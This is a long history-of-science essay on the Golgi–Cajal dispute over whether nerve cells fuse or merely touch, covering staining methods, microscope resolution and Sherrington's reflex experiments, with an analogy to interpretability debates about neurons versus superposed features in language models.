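# The Golgi–Cajal dispute, the electron microscope, and whether better instruments can settle disputes about AI internals

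## Background: two disputes about what a network is made of

The Golgi–Cajal dispute was a long disagreement among anatomists, beginning in the 1870s, about how nerve cells connect. Supporters of the reticular theory held that nerve cells fuse into one continuous net. Supporters of the neuron doctrine held that nerve cells are separate, touch only at special junctions, and are the units of the nervous system's structure, development and function. The dispute is named after Camillo Golgi, the Italian physician who defended the reticular theory, and Santiago Ramón y Cajal, the Spanish anatomist who argued for separate cells. In the 1950s, electron micrographs showed a gap about 20 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide at the junctions, and many accounts of the dispute end there.

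AI researchers now have their own dispute about the parts of a network. An artificial neural network, the kind of program behind a chatbot, contains many small computing units, also called neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) notes that interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside such programs, have argued for years about whether each unit means something on its own or the meaning lies in patterns spread across many units. If a better microscope ended the older dispute, better measurement might end this one too, but that depends on what the microscope actually decided and how alike the two questions are.

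Neuroscientists and AI researchers both use the word "neuron", which is confusing because the things they mean are only loosely alike. A biological neuron is a living cell, while a neuron in an artificial network is a step of arithmetic.

### Nerve cells, fused or touching

A nerve cell has a cell body, which contains the nucleus, and two kinds of branches. The dendrites fork repeatedly and mostly receive signals. The axon, normally just one per cell, carries signals away from the cell body, sometimes over a long distance, then splits into fine terminal branches that end on the dendrites or bodies of other nerve cells. The German anatomist Otto Deiters, who had described both kinds of branches by 1863, called dendrites "protoplasmic processes" and the axon an "axis cylinder", according to *The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb*, a history of early theories of the synapse. Golgi and Cajal were still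 using those terms in 1906. A membrane less than ten nanometres thick encloses the whole cell.

The two sides disagreed about what happens to that membrane where the axon of one cell reaches the dendrite of another. If the cells are continuous, the membrane of one runs into the membrane of the other, and they share a single interior with no boundary between them. If they are contiguous, each cell keeps its own complete membrane and the two surfaces touch. In his Nobel lecture, *The structure and connexions of neurons*, Ramón y Cajal (1906) described nerve cells as related "in contiguity but not in continuity". He supposed that a granular cement, or some special conducting substance, kept the surfaces closely in contact. A narrow gap between two whole membranes is therefore strong evidence against fusion, though it differs a little from what Cajal had imagined.

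The answer mattered because the two theories imply different accounts of how a signal travels. In a continuous net, a nerve impulse flows without interruption (DeFelipe, 2025, *Cajal and the discovery of the Golgi method*). If the cells are separate, something has to carry the impulse from one to the next, and anatomists had to explain how. Cajal at one stage compared the transfer to a current crossing the junction between two cables. The English physiologist Charles Sherrington gave the junction between nerve cells its modern name, the synapse, in 1897.

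In *The neuron doctrine*, Golgi (1906) described the net as a "nerve organ" with a fundamental part in the work of the nervous system. He held that fibres from many cells entered it, divided repeatedly, and lost their individuality. On that view, anyone who studied nerve cells one at a time would be looking for function in the wrong place.

The neuron doctrine also made claims about how nerve cells develop and function, not only about gaps between them. Golgi, who opposed the doctrine, fairly summarized it as holding that a nerve cell derives from a single embryonic cell, remains one cell in the adult, and is a physiological unit. A picture of a junction in adult tissue can show that two cells are separate there, but it cannot show how either cell developed in the embryo or that the nervous system works cell by cell.

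### What a light microscope can separate

Golgi and Cajal both worked with light microscopes, and a light microscope has a limit that no care in polishing lenses removes. Light is a wave, and even a perfect lens spreads the light from a single point into a small disc. When two points lie close enough together their discs merge and the eye sees one. The smallest distance at which an instrument can still show two points as separate is its resolution. For a light microscope it is roughly

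d = λ / (2 × NA)

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. With green light of 550 nanometres and a very good oil-immersion lens (NA 1.4), d comes to about 196 nanometres. In ordinary use the figure is a little worse: a histology teaching site from Penn State Health gives about 250 nanometres, roughly a thousand times finer than the unaided eye.

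The synaptic cleft, the gap between the two membranes at a chemical synapse, is about 20 nanometres wide, or 10 to 20 in DeFelipe's account. That is about a tenth of the smallest distance a light microscope can resolve. Even with the membranes on either side included, the structure is only some 35 nanometres across, which is still too small to resolve. Two separate cells and two fused cells would therefore look the same at that point. Higher magnification doesn't help, because it enlarges the blur along with the rest of the image.

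Copying the microscope's image accurately did not prevent mistakes either. DeFelipe reproduces an 1893 drawing by the Russian histologist Aleksander Dogiel that mistakenly shows two nerve cells from the human retina joined by a thick shared dendrite. Dogiel made it with a camera lucida, a device that lays the microscope's image over the drawing paper so that the user can trace it.

This arithmetic applies only to the junction. The rest of a nerve cell is much larger, and a light microscope shows the cell body and the larger branches clearly. An anatomist could follow a fibre, see it end in a knob or a cluster of fine branches against another cell, and draw inferences from that. But the microscope could not resolve the last few dozen nanometres, so it could not show whether the two cells were joined or separate. Golgi used this uncertainty to argue that people supposed nerve cells in the embryo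 to be independent "only because we cannot prove that more intimate connections do exist".

### An artificial network, from the numbers up

An artificial neural network turns one list of numbers into another by repeating a few simple operations a very large number of times. A network neuron with two inputs, for example, multiplies each input by a fixed number, called a weight, and adds the results. If the inputs are 2 and 3 and the weights are 0.5 and −1, the sum is 1 − 3 = −2. The network neuron then passes this sum through a nonlinearity, a fixed rule whose graph is not a straight line. One common rule replaces every negative number with zero, so the output is 0. If the second weight were 1, the sum and the output would both be 4. The output is called the network neuron's activation, and it is a single number for each pair of inputs.

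Without the nonlinearity, a deep network could compute no more than a single step can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

A layer is a row of network neurons that all work on the same inputs, each with its own weights. The outputs of one layer feed the next. A training procedure sets the weights, starting with random values and adjusting them gradually over a vast number of examples to improve the network's outputs. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every new input. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) write in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that weights describe "the direct effect of each unit on another" in every context.

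A language model cuts its text into short pieces, called tokens, and represents each token by a long list of numbers. This list, called the residual stream, runs through the whole model, and every layer reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back in. One part of each layer, called attention, moves information between tokens. The other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), contains the neurons that the present dispute concerns. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, define a neuron as a unit in the middle of the MLP whose output is a single number computed after the nonlinearity. In many recent models that number can be strongly negative as well as positive, because the unit puts one weighted sum through the nonlinearity and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum.

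Each network neuron has a fixed list of numbers, one for each dimension of the stream. It multiplies this list by its activation and adds the result to the stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). We can therefore ask which inputs activate a network neuron and what it adds to the stream when it is active.

For anyone who has a copy of the model, all of this is open to inspection. A program can print every weight and record every activation to the last digit that the computer stores. It can also change them one at a time. The *Neuron Persona Library*, a website from October 2026, gives an idea of how far this goes. Its makers took Qwen3-8B, a freely downloadable language model with 36 layers of 12,288 network neurons, or 442,368 in all. They pushed each one up and then down, by adding its own fixed list to the stream or subtracting it,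 and each time asked the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 4 per cent, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. With one particular network neuron in layer 7 pushed up, it answered that it was a smallpox virus. No anatomist has ever had access of this kind to a brain. (It has small impurities of its own: under strong pushes about a third of the replies changed when only the grouping of the computations changed.)

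This much access has not led to understanding. In *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023), the AI company Anthropic wrote that researchers know the exact mathematics of a trained network, because each neuron performs simple arithmetic, but do not know why that arithmetic produces the behaviour they see.

### Single neurons or patterns

The dispute about artificial networks is over which pieces of the activity a person should name and study to understand what the network is doing. Nobody disputes where one neuron ends and another begins, because the program's code defines that.

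A toy example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* shows why single neurons might be the wrong pieces to divide a network into. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Neuron 1 means nothing alone, and someone who catalogued the inputs that activate it would find a mixture of cats and chairs. Such a code can represent many concepts in a large network. Three neurons give only three pairs, but the 12,288 in one layer of Qwen3-8B give more than 75 million. The drawback is that combinations can be confused, since a cat on a chair would activate all three neurons and so also suggest bread.

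Researchers call a network neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things, and they call a property of the input that the network represents internally a feature. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. These are directions in a space with one axis for each neuron, where a layer's activations at one moment are the coordinates of a point. Those axes are called the neuron basis, but other axes can describe the same point. If two neurons both have activation 3, one can report "3 and 3", or draw a new axis along the diagonal between them and report "4.24 along the diagonal and 0 across it". Both reports contain the same information. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding better axes than the neurons supply. It is a second network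 trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned list of directions.

Opinion is divided as of late 2026. Turner and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in August that each neuron's activation contributes to multiple features, in ways that depend on context, and that this is one of the main obstacles to reading a network's weights directly. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues nearly the opposite, that the network's own mechanisms are its legible building blocks and that researchers misread the evidence that persuaded them otherwise. Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, defend neurons as meaningful units but accept that some are polysemantic. The idea that concepts need not correspond to single units is much older than these models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron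 Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1986 work, then presents evidence that neurons are better units of analysis than most people in the field had assumed.

The camps in the two disputes match loosely at best. Golgi's net resembles the patterns spread over many units, and Cajal's separate cells resemble the individual neurons. But whether two nerve cells fuse at a given junction is a fact about a particular place in the tissue, and an instrument with fine enough resolution can make that place visible. It is much less obvious where one would look to learn whether "3 and 3" or "4.24 along the diagonal" is the right description.

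### The history as people usually tell it

The familiar version of the older dispute begins in 1871, when the German anatomist Joseph von Gerlach proposed that the nervous system forms a single continuous network. Two years later Golgi announced a silver stain that turned a few nerve cells black, including their branches, and left the rest unstained. Golgi thought the stained tissue showed a network, but Cajal, who took up the same stain in the late 1880s, saw separate cells. The two men shared the Nobel Prize in 1906 and contradicted each other in their lectures, given on consecutive days in Stockholm. Neither could prove his case, because the gap between cells was too small to see with their microscopes. In this version, the electron microscope later revealed the gap and proved Cajal right.

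Accounts with that ending are easy to find. Sabbatini, in *Neurons and Synapses*, dates the "definitive morphological proof" to 1954, and Bock (2013), in *Cajal, Golgi, Nansen, Schäfer and the Neuron Doctrine*, writes that the electron microscopes of the 1950s provided "final proof". By these accounts, the proof came a little over eighty years after Gerlach's proposal.

The story is a sound precedent for artificial networks only if its individual claims are accurate, so each needs checking against the record. The claim that the question stayed open until the 1950s is doubtful. Golgi, who was on the losing side, said in a 1906 lecture that the neuron doctrine was going out of favour, but he conceded that most physiologists, anatomists and pathologists still supported it. That was almost half a century before anyone saw the gap between neurons. Despite the talk of final proof, Bock spends much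 of the article on observations, going back to 1877, against the idea that neurons form a continuous net. The stain also fits poorly into a story about the power of instruments, because Golgi and Cajal used the same stain and similar microscopes but reported opposite things.

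## 1871 to 1891: two theories drawn from the same stained tissue

### Gerlach's net

Joseph von Gerlach, professor of anatomy at Erlangen, set out his theory in 1871 and 1872. The usual dyes of the time, carmine and haematoxylin, coloured a nerve cell's body and the first stretch of its branches but left the finest branches invisible. Gerlach had improved the staining by mixing carmine with ammonia and by introducing gold chloride, a metal salt that brought out more of the fibres. With these stains he saw a very fine mesh in the grey matter of the spinal cord, the cerebellum and the cerebral cortex, according to *The influence of James and Darwin on Cajal* (Ferreira, Nogueira and DeFelipe, 2014).

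He concluded that there were two connected nets. The first was made of the fused dendrites of neighbouring cells, and the second was made of axons. Some axons came straight from a cell body and others arose from the dendritic net, so a signal could travel from cell to cell by two routes. This built on earlier work by Deiters, who had used a needle under the microscope to tease single cells out of an ox's spinal cord and had drawn fine extra fibres growing from their dendrites.

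Since 1839 biologists had increasingly agreed that all tissues consist of separate cells, but Gerlach's net made the nervous system an exception. Bock finds it puzzling that so many good anatomists accepted this. But they could not see where a fine branch ended, and a continuous net at least explained how a signal got from one cell to the next.

### A stain that leaves most cells invisible

Golgi developed his black reaction in his apartment kitchen at Abbiategrasso, near Milan, where he was chief physician of a hospital for the chronically ill. He published a short notice in August 1873. Colleagues complained that his notes were too thin to follow, so he gave the recipe in great detail in a paper from the 1880s, *Sur l'anatomie microscopique des organes centraux du système nerveux*.

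He cut fresh brain or spinal cord into blocks about a centimetre across and put them in a 2 per cent solution of potassium dichromate, a salt that hardens tissue. Over the following weeks he raised the strength towards 5 per cent. He rinsed the blocks in old silver solution, then moved them to fresh silver nitrate, usually at 0.75 per cent, for 24 to 30 hours. As the silver soaked in, it reacted with the dichromate to form silver chromate, an opaque solid that filled some cells and turned them black. He then washed the blocks in alcohol, sliced them, cleared the slices in creosote and turpentine, and covered them with a thin layer of resin.

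The difficulty was the timing. In summer a block might be ready for the silver after 15 or 20 days in dichromate, but in winter it could need a month and a half, and the useful period could last for months. Golgi therefore started with many small blocks and tried one or two in silver every few days. In cold weather he kept the jars by the laboratory stove.

Even when the reaction worked, it blackened only 1 to 5 per cent of the cells in view, for reasons nobody has fully explained. This sparse staining was the method's great strength, because grey matter is densely packed. If the branches of a hundred cells cross in one small region and all of them turn black, the observer sees a black patch. With one to five cells stained, each branch stands out against a clear yellow background. Golgi wrote that staining everything at once would produce hopeless confusion. Sparse staining also let him use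 thick slices, which contain more of each branch's length. Bentivoglio, Cotrufo and colleagues (2019), in *The Original Histological Slides of Camillo Golgi and His Discoveries*, measured two of his surviving sections at 150 to 200 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre).

But sparse staining made the disputed junctions between cells harder to study. If 5 per cent of cells turned black at random, both cells would be black at only one junction in 400. At 1 per cent, it would be one in 10,000. The stain also did not always reach the end of a fibre. Golgi noted that early in the reaction the silver usually coloured only a very short piece of the axon. When a branch seemed to stop, an observer had to judge whether it had ended or continued unstained.

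### Golgi's own net

Golgi rejected the half of Gerlach's theory that held that dendrites joined in a net, though the two men are often grouped together. In his monograph of the 1880s, *Sulla fina anatomia degli organi centrali del sistema nervoso*, he dismissed the essentials of the accepted ideas of Gerlach and others as a series of "anatomical hypotheses". He complained that anatomists had been drawing tidy schemes to suit physiology instead of describing what they could see. His own preparations showed dendrites ending freely, many of them in a small swelling or against the wall of a blood vessel.

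Anatomists had thought that the axon did not branch, but Golgi found that it did. He distinguished two types of nerve cell by how their axons branched. In the first, the axon gives off side branches but remains a recognisable fibre over a long distance. In the second, it divides repeatedly near the cell until nobody can follow it. Golgi's diffuse net consisted of the side branches of the first type, the whole axons of the second, and the fine divisions of fibres arriving from elsewhere.

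Golgi believed that dendrites did not connect nerve cells, and proposed that they fed the cell instead. He noted that dendrites lie close to blood vessels, and he also had evidence from the anglerfish. Most of its giant nerve cells have no dendrites, and blood vessels enter the cell body itself, as one would expect if dendrites normally supplied the cell. When a colleague, Monti, blocked small arteries in the brain, the damage began at the tips of the dendrites that pointed towards the blocked vessel. Golgi allowed that dendrites might also take part in nervous activity, but he thought that axons were mainly responsible for connecting cells.

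He based his functional argument on how far those axons spread. A single fibre, he wrote, could connect with an immense number of nerve cells, some in quite different parts of the brain. That was hard to reconcile with the idea that each cell does its own job, or that each function has a sharply bounded area. He accepted that a given set of fibres goes mostly to one territory, but he thought the territories merged gradually into each other.

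Golgi's best example was the dentate gyrus, a fold of tissue in the hippocampus. Its small cells send their axons into a layer where the axons split into extremely fine filaments. Fibres from the other side split up in the same layer and interlace with these filaments. Golgi could find no path from a single incoming fibre to a single cell, only a common region between all the fibres and all the cells. He concluded that the cells of the dentate gyrus act as a group, and he thought the same of the nervous system generally.

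None of this strictly required the fibres to fuse. Golgi believed that some fibres in the spinal cord did join, but he recalled in 1906 that when he first described the net there, he had added that there was no need to suppose a material union between them. Fibres running so close together without an insulating sheath could pass an impulse by contact. But he could not accept that each cell works independently. A gap between two membranes would have been evidence against the joined fibres he thought he had seen, but it would not have answered the argument from the dentate gyrus.

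The weakness of Golgi's case was that he inferred function from anatomy. *Golgi, Cajal and neurophysiology*, a historical article, notes that neither man paid much attention to the physiologists of the time, perhaps because both felt that the microscope alone could answer questions about function. Golgi's slides were also hardest to read where axons seemed to merge. Bentivoglio and colleagues re-examined the slides and think he probably lost track of single fibres where bundles crossed at different depths in the thick sections.

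### What Cajal changed

Cajal had read about the black reaction in a French textbook that gave it a few indifferent lines, and he had not thought it worth trying. In 1887, by his own account, the psychiatrist Luis Simarro showed him some good examples in Madrid, and he took it up at once. (Bock mentions a slide in Cajal's hand dated 1886, so the year may be wrong.)

Cajal first changed the method by repeating the treatment. After the silver bath, he returned the block of tissue to dichromate mixed with osmic acid for a day or two, then put it back in silver for another day. This "double impregnation" gave fuller and more reliable staining. The chemistry was still largely Golgi's, and Golgi had published his own osmium variant.

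The second change, which mattered more for the dispute, was that Cajal began using embryos and very young animals, including birds. In adult animals, a fatty sheath called myelin surrounds many axons and keeps the silver out, so the stained part of an axon may stop where the sheath begins. The axons of the younger animals had not yet grown sheaths, and their nerve cells were smaller, so more of each cell fit into a single slice. Cajal later wrote that the final branches of the axon appeared "perfectly free" in this tissue. *A historical reflection of the contributions of Cajal and Golgi* (De Carlos and Borrell, 2007) describes how he also varied the time in solution according to the animal, its age and the part of the brain.

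Cajal published his first results in 1888, on the cerebellum of birds. The large cells of the cerebellum, called Purkinje cells, lie in a row beneath a layer that contains much smaller, star-shaped cells. Cajal followed the axons of these small cells and saw their branches end around the bodies of the Purkinje cells, enclosing them like a basket. In the same journal volume, he described the axons of light-sensitive cells in the bird's retina ending freely. A few months later, he described fibres in the cerebellum that climb along the dendrites of a Purkinje cell and closely follow their shape.

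Golgi had followed axons until they became too fine to see, but Cajal could identify where an axon ended and which cell it ended on. The axon's last branches traced the outline of that cell. This was evidence against a general net, because there is no obvious reason why the branches would follow one particular cell if axons simply dissolved into a net.

But the 1888 work did not prove separation, because the junction was too small for the microscope to resolve. *The dendritic spine story* (DeFelipe, 2015) quotes Cajal as saying that he and his colleagues had "not been able to see" any fusion between the branches of different axons. Cajal had used young tissue, and Golgi pointed out that even if nerve cells begin life separate, they may not stay separate. When Cajal went on to call each nerve cell "an absolutely autonomous physiological canton", he was inferring function from dead tissue.

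Golgi disputed the observation as well. He said he had checked the axons of those same small cells and found that they merely passed near the Purkinje cells on their way down to the net in the layer below.

Cajal soon extended his conclusions to signalling. If axons end on dendrites and cell bodies, dendrites must help conduct signals, not just feed the cell. To find the direction of travel, he looked at the eye and the nose, where signals start at the outside and move inwards. There the dendrites always faced the source and the axons pointed away from it. In 1891 he proposed a general rule, which he called dynamic polarization, that signals travel from the dendrites to the axon.

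Hardly anyone outside Spain had noticed Cajal's papers, so in October 1889 he travelled at his own expense to a congress of anatomists in Berlin, taking his slides and his Zeiss microscope. Albert von Kölliker, the most respected German histologist and a former supporter of Gerlach's theory, looked at the slides, repeated the work at home, and confirmed the results within months. *Cajal, the neuronal theory and the idea of brain plasticity* lists half a dozen other leading anatomists who came to agree with him in 1890 and 1891.

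### His, Forel and Nansen

Three men had questioned the continuous net before Cajal published anything on it, and only one of them relied on the black reaction.

Wilhelm His, professor of anatomy at Leipzig, studied human embryos stained with ordinary haematoxylin. In October 1886 he reported that the early nervous system is a mass of independent cells from which nerve fibres grow. He suggested that a fibre might affect another part without being continuous with it. Cajal added to this in 1890, when he found a cone-shaped swelling at the tip of growing axons in a three-day chick embryo and took it to be the part that pushes forward through the tissue. Golgi objected that His had relied on ordinary stains, which showed far less of an embryo's nerve cells than the black reaction did.

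August Forel, professor of psychiatry in Zurich, cut bundles of nerve fibres in the brain and looked later to see what had withered. In January 1887 he reported that the damage stayed within the cells whose fibres he had cut, whereas in a truly continuous net one might expect it to spread to their neighbours. The test was valuable in the 1880s because it did not depend on seeing the junction between cells. But it was indirect, since a branch that depends on its own cell body for survival could wither only as far as that cell's limits even if it were joined to another cell there. Golgi denied that degeneration counted against a net at all.

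Fridtjof Nansen, then a young museum curator in Bergen and later famous as a polar explorer, went to Pavia in 1886 to learn more about the black reaction. He used it on simple sea animals, examined a great many preparations, and wrote in 1887 that he had not found "one anastomosis of indubitable nature", meaning one certain case of two branches fusing. Like Cajal, he concluded that nerve cells do not, as a rule, join directly. But according to Golgi, Nansen also thought that the mesh of fibres, rather than the cells, was the seat of nervous activity, which was close to Golgi's own view.

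### One word for several claims

Between October and December 1891 Wilhelm Waldeyer, professor of anatomy in Berlin, reviewed this work in six articles for a German medical weekly. He had done no research on how nerve cells connect, and Cajal later remarked rather sourly that Waldeyer had popularised his results and invented the word "neuron". Waldeyer wrote that the nervous system consists of innumerable neurons, "anatomically and genetically independent of each other". By "genetically" he meant in their origin.

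That sentence contains two claims, and the doctrine soon had four. The anatomical claim is that each nerve cell, with all its branches, is one separate body. The developmental claim is that it grows from a single embryonic cell. The functional claim is that it is the working unit of the nervous system. Golgi noticed that this claim was missing from Waldeyer's summary and appeared only at the end of the articles. The trophic claim is that the cell keeps its own branches alive, so a branch cut off from the cell body dies.

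The evidence for the four claims was unequal. Wilhelm His had supported the developmental claim directly. Forel's experiments were better evidence for the trophic claim than for the anatomical one, which rested mainly on free endings and on a failure to find fusions. The functional claim was the least secure, since none of this work had tested whether cells act singly or in groups. Cajal's rule about the direction of conduction was a separate addition, and Waldeyer had written that conduction could run either way between the cell body and the terminal branches.

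### Same stain, different specimens

Since the equipment was so similar, DeFelipe attributes the disagreement to interpretation, above all to Cajal's eye for detail. This is partly right. In 1888, Cajal saw tiny spines along the dendrites of Purkinje cells and at first suspected stray silver. He decided they were real because they appeared constantly, even where the rest of the staining was delicate. Golgi and Kölliker saw the same kind of spines and took them for silver crystals.

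But their specimens differed. Cajal's slices were about 100 micrometres thick, perhaps half the thickness of the Golgi sections that survive, and he chose tissue in which axons were still short and bare. Golgi did use newborn animals and even fetuses for the spinal cord, but he did not make young tissue central to his method the way Cajal did.

Each man's expectations also affected what he drew. In *The diffuse nervous network of Camillo Golgi*, Raviola and Mazzarello (2011) re-examined the drawings Golgi published between 1873 and 1885. Those of the cerebellum and the olfactory bulb showed the branching ends of axons as independent of one another, which would have supported Cajal's case. In his 1906 lecture, when he was defending his network theory, Golgi instead showed a whole layer of the cerebellum filled with fused fibres.

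Like the black reaction, gold chloride, which Gerlach had introduced as a stain, was used to support both theories. In 1877 the English physiologist Edward Schäfer stained the nerve fibres of jellyfish with it and reported that every fibre was entirely distinct from every other.

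## 1891 to 1953: how most scientists were persuaded before anyone saw the gap

By 1900 the neuron doctrine had more support than any other theory of how the nervous system is organised, according to DeFelipe. The free endings that Cajal saw in silver-stained tissue had won over many anatomists, but a fibre that seems to end may only have stopped taking up the stain. The doctrine's supporters therefore needed evidence that did not depend on seeing where a fibre stopped, and they found it in damaged nerves and in the reflexes of frogs and dogs.

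### Cutting a fibre

When a nerve fibre is cut, the part separated from the cell body breaks down. Anatomists called this Waller's law. The cell body can also be damaged, as it was in Forel's experiments on cut nerve roots, which *The discovery of the growth cone* recounts.

Cajal, like Forel before him, based his case for independent nerve cells on where degeneration stopped after an injury. If a severed piece of a cell had been fused with a general net, it would still be continuous with living cells, which might keep it alive. In practice, the piece died to the ends of its own branches, and the damage went no further. *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience* (Parker, 2018) quotes Cajal's conclusion that without independent cells nobody could explain "the precise localisation of degeneration" after such injuries.

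Parker calls Cajal's degeneration studies definitive, which is a little strong, because the objection to Forel's work still applied. Even if cells were joined, each might keep only its own branches alive. But anyone who defended the net now had to add that assumption, for which there was no separate evidence.

In 1906 Golgi called the proof from Waller's law "completely worthless" and asked what entitled anyone to apply the law to the unity of the cell. He thought degeneration reflected a general effect on whole territories of the nervous system.

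Cajal spent two years studying how cut nerves grow back. Several opponents of the neuron doctrine, including Albrecht Bethe, held that a nerve fibre forms from a chain of many small cells that fuse end to end. If so, a nerve cell and its axon would not be one cell. Cajal cut the sciatic nerve in young rabbits, cats and dogs, killed the animals about three days later, and stained the stump. He could follow single fibres from the old part, which still had its fatty sheath, into a thin new part without one. Many of the new branches pointed into the scar and ended in a small ball.

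The other side's best evidence came from nerves that seemed to have regrown on their own. Experimenters had cut a nerve, put an obstacle between the two ends, and found three or four months later that the far piece often contained new fibres. They saw no nerve fibres in the scar between the ends, so the far piece seemed to have made its own. Cajal and the Romanian neurologist Marinesco stained the scars with a silver method that also showed fibres without sheaths, and found large numbers of them that had grown round the obstacle, often by long detours.

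Some of the best support for Cajal came from Golgi's own laboratory, where his student Perroncito found that regrowth starts as early as the second day and that new fibres always come from old fibres still attached to their cells. Golgi reported this result fairly in his Nobel lecture and denied only that it proved the neuron doctrine, because showing that fibres grow from the centre is not the same as showing that each fibre comes from one particular cell.

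### Sherrington's argument from reflexes

Charles Sherrington met Cajal in 1894, when Cajal came to lecture at the Royal Society. Cajal stayed at Sherrington's London home for two weeks and turned the guest room into a laboratory, according to Distillations' *A Cold Day in Stockholm* (2023). Sherrington studied reflexes, which are automatic responses such as a dog drawing up its leg when something hurts its foot. Every reflex involves at least two nerve cells, one connected to the sense organ and one to the muscle, which meet in the grey matter of the brain or spinal cord. A nerve trunk, by contrast, is only a bundle of fibres. Sherrington compared how signals pass through a reflex pathway and a nerve trunk, and listed about a dozen differences, four of which matter most here.

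Delay is the easiest to measure. A signal in a frog's nerve travels about 3 centimetres per millisecond. Sherrington put the whole path of the dog's leg reflex at two thirds of a metre, which would take about 22 milliseconds at that speed. He added 5 milliseconds for the muscle to start moving, so the leg should have responded after about 27, but it usually took between 60 and 120. Very strong stimuli could cut the time to 30 or even 22 milliseconds, though nobody had good evidence that weak signals travel appreciably more slowly along a nerve trunk. The dog's scratch reflex uses the same motor nerves to the leg, yet it usually took between 140 and 500 milliseconds. The extra time therefore had to arise somewhere in the grey matter.

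A continuous net could explain part of this, and Sherrington allowed that signals might move more slowly in very thin branches. But it is harder to see why thin branches would slow a weak signal so much more than a strong one. A boundary between cells easily explains the difference, because a strong signal builds up enough effect on the far side sooner.

Sherrington also tested a suggestion by Cajal and several others that nerve cells might move to touch each other when a signal arrived, which could explain the delay. He started a reflex with a weak stimulus, then suddenly strengthened it partway through. If the delay came from making contact, the second response should have been much faster, since the contact already existed. Over 30 trials, the first response took 48 milliseconds on average and the second took 38. He thought this difference was too small and concluded that the delay came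 from the signal crossing between the cells.

The second difference was direction. A nerve fibre stimulated in the middle conducts both ways, but a reflex runs only from the sensory side to the motor side. Nothing obvious would stop a signal from running backwards in an unbroken net, but if the cells are separate, the surface between them could let signals through in only one direction. Sherrington could compare this with jellyfish, whose nerve cells did seem to be continuous with one another. Experimenters had found that the jellyfish's net conducts in both directions.

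Summation was a third difference. One weak impulse often fails to produce a reflex, but a quick series of the same impulses succeeds. Impulses from different places can also add up. This is hard to explain if the conductor is continuous, because an impulse that reaches the grey matter should carry on. If there is a boundary between cells, each impulse can leave a small effect on the next cell, too weak to set it off alone, and these effects can accumulate.

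Inhibition was another line of evidence. *Sir Charles Sherrington*, the Nobel Prize's text of his 1932 lecture, traces it back to 1863, when the Russian physiologist Setschenov found that stimulating a frog's midbrain weakened the reflexes of its legs. In the 1890s, work on mammals showed that inhibition could be as regular as a machine. When a reflex made the muscles that bend the hind leg contract, it also made the opposing muscles relax. If one continuous net carries excitation everywhere, more input ought to produce more activity. For input to reduce activity, the signal must be able to have an opposite effect on some of the cells it reaches, and a junction between separate cells is a natural place for that to happen.

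Sherrington had placed these peculiarities in the grey matter, so he considered which part of it could produce them. He ruled out the supporting cells because they also occur in white matter, where conduction is ordinary. Cell bodies seemed unlikely because most experiments on them, including one by Bethe on a crab, suggested that signals do not change character there. The fine branches were continuations of ordinary nerve fibres. That left the place where one cell meets the next. He also pointed out that the junction between a nerve and a muscle has several of the same peculiarities, though usually less marked, and almost everyone agreed that nerve and muscle are separate cells.

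Sherrington used the word "synapse" for the junction between nerve cells, and he was careful about what it implied. In an 1897 talk in Toronto, which *The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb* quotes, he said only that impulses were "supposed" to cross an intervening substance there. In his 1906 book, he left it to anatomists to determine whether a membrane separates the cells. He accepted that many nerve cells in invertebrates seemed to be continuous, but judged that in vertebrates the anatomical evidence, including degeneration, "on the whole" favoured separation. He called a separating surface likely but did not claim that anyone had seen it.

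The reflexes and the anatomy were not completely independent arguments, because Sherrington relied on both. But his measurements did not depend on staining nerve cells, and they fitted the neuron doctrine much better than the net theory. They were also immediately useful, because if each crossing takes a certain time, a physiologist can estimate how many cells a signal has passed through. In 1908 Florence Buchanan concluded that a frog's leg reflex crosses one synapse to reach a muscle in the same leg, and that the crossing takes between 10 and 20 milliseconds.

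### Neurofibrils and terminal bulbs

In the 1890s, supporters of continuity found a new kind of evidence inside the nerve cell. Special stains revealed very fine threads, called neurofibrils, running through the cell body and its branches. The zoologist István Apáthy traced them in worms and reported that they passed from one cell into another. Bethe, working on vertebrates, thought that many fibrils entered a cell by one dendrite and left by another without connecting to anything inside. Both men believed the fibrils were the real conductors. If they were right, the boundaries between cells hardly mattered, because the fibrils ran straight through them.

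Golgi opposed the neuron doctrine, and he said that Apáthy's results, taken at face value, ought to destroy it. But Apáthy had worked on invertebrates, and Golgi saw no justification for applying the results to vertebrates. He also doubted that all the threads Bethe and others had drawn were nervous structures, and he quoted a colleague who thought that some of the nets inside cells were artefacts formed when threads stuck together during preparation.

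Cajal answered by applying a new stain of his own, the reduced silver method, to the same threads. He reported that the fibrils inside a vertebrate nerve cell form a connected net rather than running side by side like separate wires. In some fine branches they seemed to stop short of the tip, so something else had to carry the signal the rest of the way. They also changed with the animal's condition, which would be odd if they were the nervous system's fixed wiring. In hibernating lizards they clumped into thick cords, and in a young rabbit six hours at 10 °C altered them.

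These observations weakened the idea that fibrils are the only conductors, but they did not show directly that no fibril crosses from one cell to another. Cajal could say only that he had looked for crossings with five or more stains and had never found one as clear as the free endings.

In 1897 and 1898, the anatomists Hans Held and Leopold Auerbach drew the large motor cells of the spinal cord densely covered in small bulbs, the swollen ends of other cells' fibres. Cajal's silver method showed many fewer bulbs on these cells. Held and others also reported that threads ran from the bulbs into the cell underneath. Cajal accepted the bulbs but attributed the threads to "the observation of accidental images". Supporters of the neuron doctrine came to treat the crowding of the bulbs as an artefact too, but electron micrographs showed in the 1950s that it was real.

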